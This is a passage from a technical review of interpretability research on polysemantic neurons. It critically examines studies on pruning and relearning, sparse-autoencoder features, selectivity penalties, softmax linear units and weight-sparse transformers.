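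The thesis therefore gives no good evidence that removal makes units more polysemantic, and only weak evidence that it makes them less so. A better test would start with a network that has barely enough units and track each surviving unit separately.

### Language models that relearn a concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, looked at individual neurons before and after retraining. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to location names and to other words, removed the top half, and retrained the model for eight epochs.

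Removing half of a model is a much larger change than the phrase "concept neurons" suggests. These neurons also seem to be coordinates of the layers' output vectors, not units in the sense used here. In DistilBERT, for example, neuron 4148 belongs to layer 5, which fits numbering 768 coordinates per layer, starting with the embeddings. Lo and colleagues give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but their results cover 12 layers, as in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters.

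DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to recognise location names after pruning, then regained nearly all of it within two epochs of retraining. Because so little of the ability was left, the surviving neurons must have learned to support the task. It is harder to establish what they learned, because Lo and colleagues scored each neuron's "saliency" for location names by its rank, so the top 100 neurons always score 1, even in a model that can't recognise locations. The share of DistilBERT's more salient neurons in the last layer fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while the share in layer 4 rose from 14% to 20%. The researchers conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers.

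For DistilGPT2, the evidence for such a move is unreliable. In one table, 26% of the intact model's salient neurons are in the last layer, but in another only 7% are. The "before" figures in the second table closely match the "after" figures in the first, so one of the tables probably has its columns reversed. Removing random neurons also harmed DistilGPT2 more than removing the supposed concept neurons. F1 on all names fell from 0.443 to 0.219 with random removal, but only from 0.434 to 0.385 with targeted removal. The researchers' explanation is that random neurons probably don't capture concepts critical for the task, but if so, removing them should do less damage.

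Their main example of a neuron that mixes old and new meanings is DistilBERT's neuron 4148. These are the words that accounted for most of the variation in its activation:

| Stage | Top five words |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| After 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| After 4 epochs | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic |
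| After 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
| After 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

Lo and colleagues use "Damascus" as an example of a location that the neuron learned, but it is in the top five only after two epochs, and none of the final five words is a place name. "Bronze" and "Egyptian" are traces of the old list, as the paper says, and the neuron does seem to have learned something related to geography. But judging by these lists, the neuron became less polysemantic, because the original five words have little in common, while four of the final five are adjectives for nationalities or regions.

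Neuron 2405 is a better example, from a run in which the researchers removed neurons for people's names instead. Its top words before pruning were "exist", "investment", "halt", "substitution" and "dog". After eight epochs, "exist" was still among them, along with "Hoover" and "Spencer". Other neurons seem to have changed their meaning altogether. Before the researchers removed the location neurons, neuron 4983 responded most to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Peterson". Two epochs later, its top words included "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague", and none of the surnames remained.

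To measure such changes across the model, the researchers turned each neuron's top five words into vectors, averaged them, and compared the averages from before removal and after retraining. In the experiment on people's names, this similarity after eight epochs was 0.56 in layer 1 but 0.11 in layer 5 and 0.04 in layer 6. Neurons in the later layers, where the concept had been strongest, therefore kept very little of their old meaning. The measure can't count a neuron's features, so a high similarity may mean that the neuron combines an old meaning with a new one, or that it hasn't changed.

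In DistilBERT, neurons that became salient for the removed concept tended to have represented something similar before, and the researchers suggest that this prepared them to relearn it. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from this relationship, because the scores vary widely. Their suggestion is plausible, since a neuron that already responds to surnames needs to change less to detect place names than one that responds to punctuation. If they are right, retraining may often extend an existing feature instead of adding an unrelated one. Whether this makes a neuron more polysemantic depends on how broadly one defines the feature.

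### Removing near-duplicates

If several units carry almost the same information, removing all but one of them loses little and leaves the remaining units with nothing new to learn. Do and colleagues use this principle to prune small perceptrons that each reproduce one picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so every unit's activation can be drawn as an image.

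In each round, the researchers compare the activation images of every pair of units in a layer by cosine similarity. If the similarity between a unit and its closest match exceeds a threshold, the researchers delete one of the two at random, along with its incoming and outgoing weights. They then train the remaining weights further and repeat. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343. The surviving units' activation images showed clearer shapes than those of the original network, and many were symmetrical about a vertical axis.

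The researchers take this as a sign that monosemantic features had emerged. To measure this, they changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the output still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Networks pruned by similarity always scored above zero, while networks pruned to the same number of weights by three other methods scored zero on all three test pictures.

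This score measures how well a picture withstands damage, not how many features a unit carries. A zero could also mean that the pruned network's picture was unrecognisable before anyone changed a weight. In a second test, features in the pruned networks were closer to perpendicular. Deleting one of every two similar units would tend to produce that result even if the remaining units learned nothing. Do and colleagues also define features as monosemantic when they are perpendicular, but the slanted pair of polysemantic units described earlier meets that condition too.

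Still, the pictures are evidence that repeated pruning and retraining does not necessarily make the surviving units more mixed. But when one network had to reproduce three pictures, its units did not show clean features after the same pruning. One would expect this if the single-picture networks had more units than they needed.

In a separate experiment, Do and colleagues trained networks of different widths from scratch to combine three striped patterns. Networks whose units specialised in one pattern were most common at a width of six units and became rarer as the width increased. A shortage of units can't explain this, because three units would be enough for three patterns. The accidental collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe don't seem to explain it either, because they should become rarer in wider layers. One possible reason is that each unit's weights have to change less from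 their random starting values to solve the task in a wide network. The experiment used about ten runs per architecture. Because it trained new networks, it can't show how a trained network's surviving units would change after a removal.

### Whether sparse-autoencoder features survive

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the obvious substitute for a list of known features in large language models. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether dictionaries trained on intact models still work after pruning. They removed up to half of the individual weights in Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They removed no whole units and did no retraining, so their results show the immediate effect of the damage.

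The size of the removed weights matters less in their analysis than what those weights did to the activations. If pruning changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW, an input x produces an activation that is off by ΔW·x. The researchers call the average of its squared length the perturbation energy:

ε² = E‖ΔW·x‖²

A small weight on a highly active input can add more to ε² than a large weight whose input is nearly always close to zero. For a fixed autoencoder whose output doesn't change too abruptly, the average reconstruction error has a proven upper limit that grows with ε². Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and ignores the inputs. Wanda weights each connection by the average squared size of its input, and SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs.

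These are the results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B with half of the weights removed:

| Pruning method | Variance explained by the autoencoder | Selective effect of removing features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 77.8% | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 85.1% | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 82.8% | 0.026 |

The last column concerns separability. The researchers ablated the ten autoencoder features most relevant to one class of text and measured how much more this impaired a classifier for that class than classifiers for other classes. Magnitude pruning reduced this difference by 79%, and Wanda reduced it by 28%. A dictionary can therefore still reconstruct most of the activations even when its features no longer have the same specific effects.

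Middle layers degraded the most, although pruning their own weights caused the least perturbation energy. Gupte and colleagues suspect that damage from earlier layers accumulates there. Removing weights from one layer can thus make features in another less reliable.

By this standard, many of the old features survived surprisingly well, even though the model had become very bad at predicting text. Gemma-2-2B's perplexity was 212 after pruning with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT. Removing less from the early layers and more from the later ones, while keeping the total the same, lowered perplexity to 148 with Wanda and 98 with SparseGPT.

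A dictionary trained on the intact model can only show whether the original feature directions still work. It has no entries for features that retraining created, and it may miss features that moved to new directions. Gupte and colleagues propose training new autoencoders on the pruned model and comparing the features. They also mention crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two versions of a model. A crosscoder trained on a layer's activations from before removal and after retraining could show which features the remaining units kept, lost or took over.

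## Training networks to have more or fewer polysemantic neurons

When researchers remove units from a network and retrain it, any change in its polysemanticity is a side effect. They can also train networks from the start to have more or fewer selective neurons and compare how well the networks perform. This method changes only the training and leaves all the units in place.

Discouraging selectivity during training is a stronger test than ablation of whether good performance depends on selective units. An ablated network still uses weights that developed alongside the missing unit, and redundant units can hide the importance of what that unit did. If training discourages selectivity everywhere, every weight can adapt, and no selective backups remain to mask the effect. But the result is an average over the whole network, so it doesn't measure how much any particular unit matters.

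### A penalty on class selectivity

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos ran this test on image classifiers in *Selectivity considered harmful*. The class selectivity index described earlier has a gradient, so they could add it to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α·S

Here S is the network's selectivity. The researchers averaged the index over the feature maps in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many maps didn't dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective. A negative α discourages selectivity, a positive α encourages it, and zero gives ordinary training. At α = −1, lowering S from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, and multiplying the probability of the right class by 1.14 would reduce it by the same amount.

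They trained 20 networks for each value of α. These are results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as at 0 |
| 5 | higher than at 0 | about 25% |

Even the smallest positive α tested lowered accuracy significantly. Slightly negative values raised accuracy, but more negative values brought it below its normal level once selectivity dropped under about 0.10.

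On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity didn't improve accuracy but did little harm. A ResNet20 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and when it lost about 95%, accuracy changed by only 2%. In a VGG16 network, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 1%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. These experiments are good evidence that classifiers learn more class selectivity than they need. The evidence that the normal amount is harmful is weaker, because reducing selectivity improved only one of the three networks.

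### Whether the selectivity only moved

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selective directions away from the units instead of eliminating them. The researchers checked for this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations and ignores any difference that a linear transformation could remove. The penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activations.

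They also searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, but hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Those layers may have kept selective directions that no longer lined up with single units.

A network can also lower the index more simply, by adding a constant to a unit's outputs. A unit that outputs 1 for one class and 0 for all others has an index of 1. If its bias raises every output by 2, it outputs 3 and 2, and its index falls to (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. The next layer can subtract the extra 2 with its own bias, so it receives the same information as before. Canonical correlation analysis ignores constant shifts, so such shifts can't explain all the differences it found, but they might explain part of the fall in the index.

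### Class selectivity is not feature selectivity

A more serious objection is that the penalty applies to selectivity for classes, whereas polysemanticity concerns features. A unit that responds equally to m of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes has an index of (200 − m)/(198 + m). The ordinary network, trained without the penalty, had an average index of 0.35, which corresponds to a unit that responds equally to 97 classes, so its typical unit was already far from being a detector for one class. The most accurate networks had an average of 0.22, which corresponds to 128 classes.

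But a unit that responds to 97 classes may represent only one feature, like the fur detector described earlier, so lowering the index could increase polysemanticity, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

Encouraging class selectivity is an equally poor test of whether monosemantic units help. An edge detector is monosemantic, but nearly every class contains edges, so a positive α penalises it. Some of the lost accuracy may come from suppressing such useful detectors. The researchers got similar results when they applied the term only to the first or the last three layers, so the harm isn't confined to layers that detect edges.

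*Selectivity considered harmful* also cites evidence that other kinds of selectivity matter. In a 2018 study by Ukita, networks whose units were more selective for edge angle tended to perform better on new images, and ablating the most angle-selective units did more harm than ablating others. A network may therefore need units selective for certain features even if it doesn't need units selective for classes.

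### Corrupted and adversarial images

Selectivity can have effects that don't show up in accuracy on clean images. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) took networks trained with the same penalty and tested them on altered images. Some had ordinary corruptions, such as noise or blur. Others were adversarial, meaning that an algorithm had changed the pixels slightly to mislead the network as much as possible.

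Discouraging selectivity made networks more accurate on images with ordinary corruptions. For ResNet18, average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2, and accuracy improved for all 15 kinds of corruption. The larger ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15. These networks were also more accurate on clean images, but the results were similar when the researchers controlled for that.

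Adversarial images had the opposite effect, with the less selective networks losing more accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. Leavitt and Morcos found that small changes to the pixels altered the outputs of these networks more. In the more selective networks, sensitivity to such changes varied more between images and between units, which may give an attacker fewer reliable targets.

Spreading information across many units could help against independent errors but not against an attacker who pushes every unit in the same direction. For example, if 100 units each carry the same signal with an independent error, averaging them makes the error ten times smaller, but averaging doesn't reduce a shift that all 100 share.

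The relationship also held in reverse. Training networks on adversarial images made their units more class-selective, while AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image, made them less so. But selectivity did not affect performance on a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, so neither high nor low selectivity makes a network robust in general.

### Monosemantic neurons at no cost in a toy network

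The objection about classes and features doesn't apply when the experimenter knows the features. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with 512 features, each present in one example out of 64. Each network received a random compression of the features into 64 numbers and had to recover all 512 features. It had one hidden layer, usually with 1,024 neurons.

The networks all reached the same loss, but high learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two.

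The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, which act as a threshold. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 from its own feature and 0.125 of interference from other features. With a bias of −0.25 and a ReLU, it outputs 0.75 for its feature and 0 for the interference.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to make networks monosemantic, by starting the biases near −1. At first no neuron fired, so the loss had no gradient. A small penalty on the biases pulled them slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire and ordinary learning could start. They switched this penalty off for the second half of training so it couldn't distort the final result. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate. A more common method, penalising the size of the activations, worked about as well but hurt performance on the task if the penalty was too strong.

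The effect of monosemanticity on loss depended on the network's width. With more neurons than features, the networks with negative starting biases had slightly lower losses than the others. With 256 to 512 neurons, their losses were slightly higher, and with 128 or fewer there was no clear difference. Monosemantic neurons became rare when many features were present at once. Language models probably have far more features than neurons, so the best results may not carry over to them.

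The networks were also never fully monosemantic. A group of about 65 neurons still responded to most of the features, roughly one neuron for each of the 64 input numbers. The group had 33 neurons in networks with 32 inputs and 130 in networks with 128. Together, these neurons computed a rough linear estimate of the features, which adjusted the network's confidence in its answers.

### Softmax linear units

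Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make real language models more monosemantic by changing the activation function. If x is the list of a layer's sums, one per neuron, their function is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the sums into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the larger sums. Multiplying each neuron's sum by its own share then makes strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. For example, the sums (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps almost its full strength, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

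Used alone, the function made neurons easier to interpret but made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. One would expect this drop in performance if models rely on superposition. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size, after the function. In blind tests, people could then quickly explain 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest model.

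But LayerNorm also undoes much of the suppression. For example, a layer of eight neurons might represent two features of equal strength, one on a single neuron with a sum of 4 and the other spread over four neurons with sums of 2 each. After SoLU, their activation vectors have lengths of about 3.5 and 0.9. After LayerNorm, both have a length of 2.8. Elhage and colleagues concluded that features in superposition may survive in small activations, where they are even harder to find than before. The 60% therefore measures how many neurons have a clear main use, and can't show that the model has stopped mixing features.

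Anthropic, where the work took place, then moved towards finding features in models after training. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn and several of the SoLU researchers, used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer. They had also found, using models with only one active unit at a time, that sparse activations don't guarantee monosemantic neurons.

### Should training encourage or inhibit monosemantic neurons?

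Some researchers argue that language models perform better with fewer monosemantic neurons. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposed a training method for neurons that are monosemantic for some input. The update is meant to make such a neuron respond less to that input and to keep the loss low when the neuron is only weakly active.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) extends the idea to the pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the grounds that monosemantic neurons can be a sign of rote memorisation. The earlier method inhibited at most 100 neurons, while the newer one adds a penalty to the loss and can inhibit several per cent of a layer. It chooses neurons with a moving threshold because the number of active monosemantic neurons varies between batches of text. However, its "neurons" are coordinates of a transformer block's output, not units in the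 sense used here.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argue for the opposite policy. They first question whether larger models are less monosemantic. On a measure based on neurons' weights and biases, Pythia-410M scored higher than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B scored lower than Pythia-1.4B. The GPT-2 models showed no consistent trend with size either.

They then added a penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The penalty pushes the activations for different inputs to be less alike. GPT-3.5 judged what percentage of the answers met the criteria in three areas, shown here without and with the penalty:

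| Model | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

Every score rose, but some of the tests seem to have been small. The first model's sycophancy scores are consistent with a test of 45 questions, in which case the doubling reflects a change of five answers. The results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty.

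More importantly, dissimilar activations don't imply monosemantic neurons. In the slanted pair from earlier, one feature produces the activations (1, 1)/√2 and the other (1, −1)/√2. These are at right angles, so they count as perfectly dissimilar, yet both neurons respond to both features. Also, in Llama, Yan and colleagues apply the penalty to the up-projection's output, before the gate has produced the units' activations. Their results support more varied activations during preference training but are weak evidence for monosemantic neurons.

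The two sides also intervene at different stages of training and measure different quantities, so both could be right about their own experiments. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, calls the question unsettled.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to discourage mixing is to limit each neuron's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

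Jermyn and colleagues had also tried sparse connections, but they chose the connections at random and fixed them before training, and the loss rose sharply. Here the network can learn which connections to keep.

To measure how tangled a model was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a connection point to the residual stream) a switch, and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the circuit small. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

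At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting text. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank its circuits and made it better at predicting text.

The researchers tested the circuits with two kinds of ablation. The model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average, but performance dropped severely when they ablated only the circuit's nodes, so the rest of the model could not fully compensate. Because these tests ablate sets of nodes, they don't show what each node contributes.

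The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects both single and double quotation marks. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones, and an attention head copies this value to the end of the string. A different circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that long lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and they found that this happened even in dense models of similar ability.

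A small circuit doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, because a neuron can take part in several small circuits. Only some of the nodes that Gao and colleagues examined had one meaning across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

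*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of the weights in dense models.

### Wide layers with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, also limited activations, but more strictly and in much wider layers. Their main model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer. For each token, only the eight most active neurons keep their activations, and the rest are set to exactly zero. Unlike SoLU, this leaves no small activations for a later LayerNorm to enlarge.

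To score a neuron, a language model described the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 other passages also activated it. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows averages for 100 neurons per model:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |

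Width alone therefore accounts for little of the gain. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the smaller dense model's loss. Across 35 models, the loss approximately followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where K is the number of active neurons and M is the layer's width divided by the residual stream's. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets that. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the formula doesn't account for variation between training runs.

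Ablation again revealed small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gave "eat" 95% of its normal probability with all but 11 neurons set to zero. Zero is a natural replacement value because almost every neuron is at zero almost all the time. When the researchers ablated only those 11 neurons, "eat" kept 20% of its normal probability, so other neurons could still partly support the prediction.

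Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse neurons. This fits the idea that a shortage of neurons leads to superposition. But the experiment used newly trained layers, so it doesn't show that removing neurons from a trained layer would make the remaining neurons more polysemantic.

### Splitting neurons without training

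It is also possible to make neurons more selective without training. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split single neurons of trained vision models into several subunits. They group the images that excite a neuron by which units in the previous layer were responsible, then divide the neuron's weights w among the subunits so that

w₁ + w₂ + … = w

The subunits' sums therefore add up to exactly the original neuron's sum, so the model's outputs don't change. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans might become three subunits, each responding mainly to one of them. Performance doesn't require a single unit to produce all three responses, but the model adds the subunits back together before the next layer, which still receives the same mixed activation.
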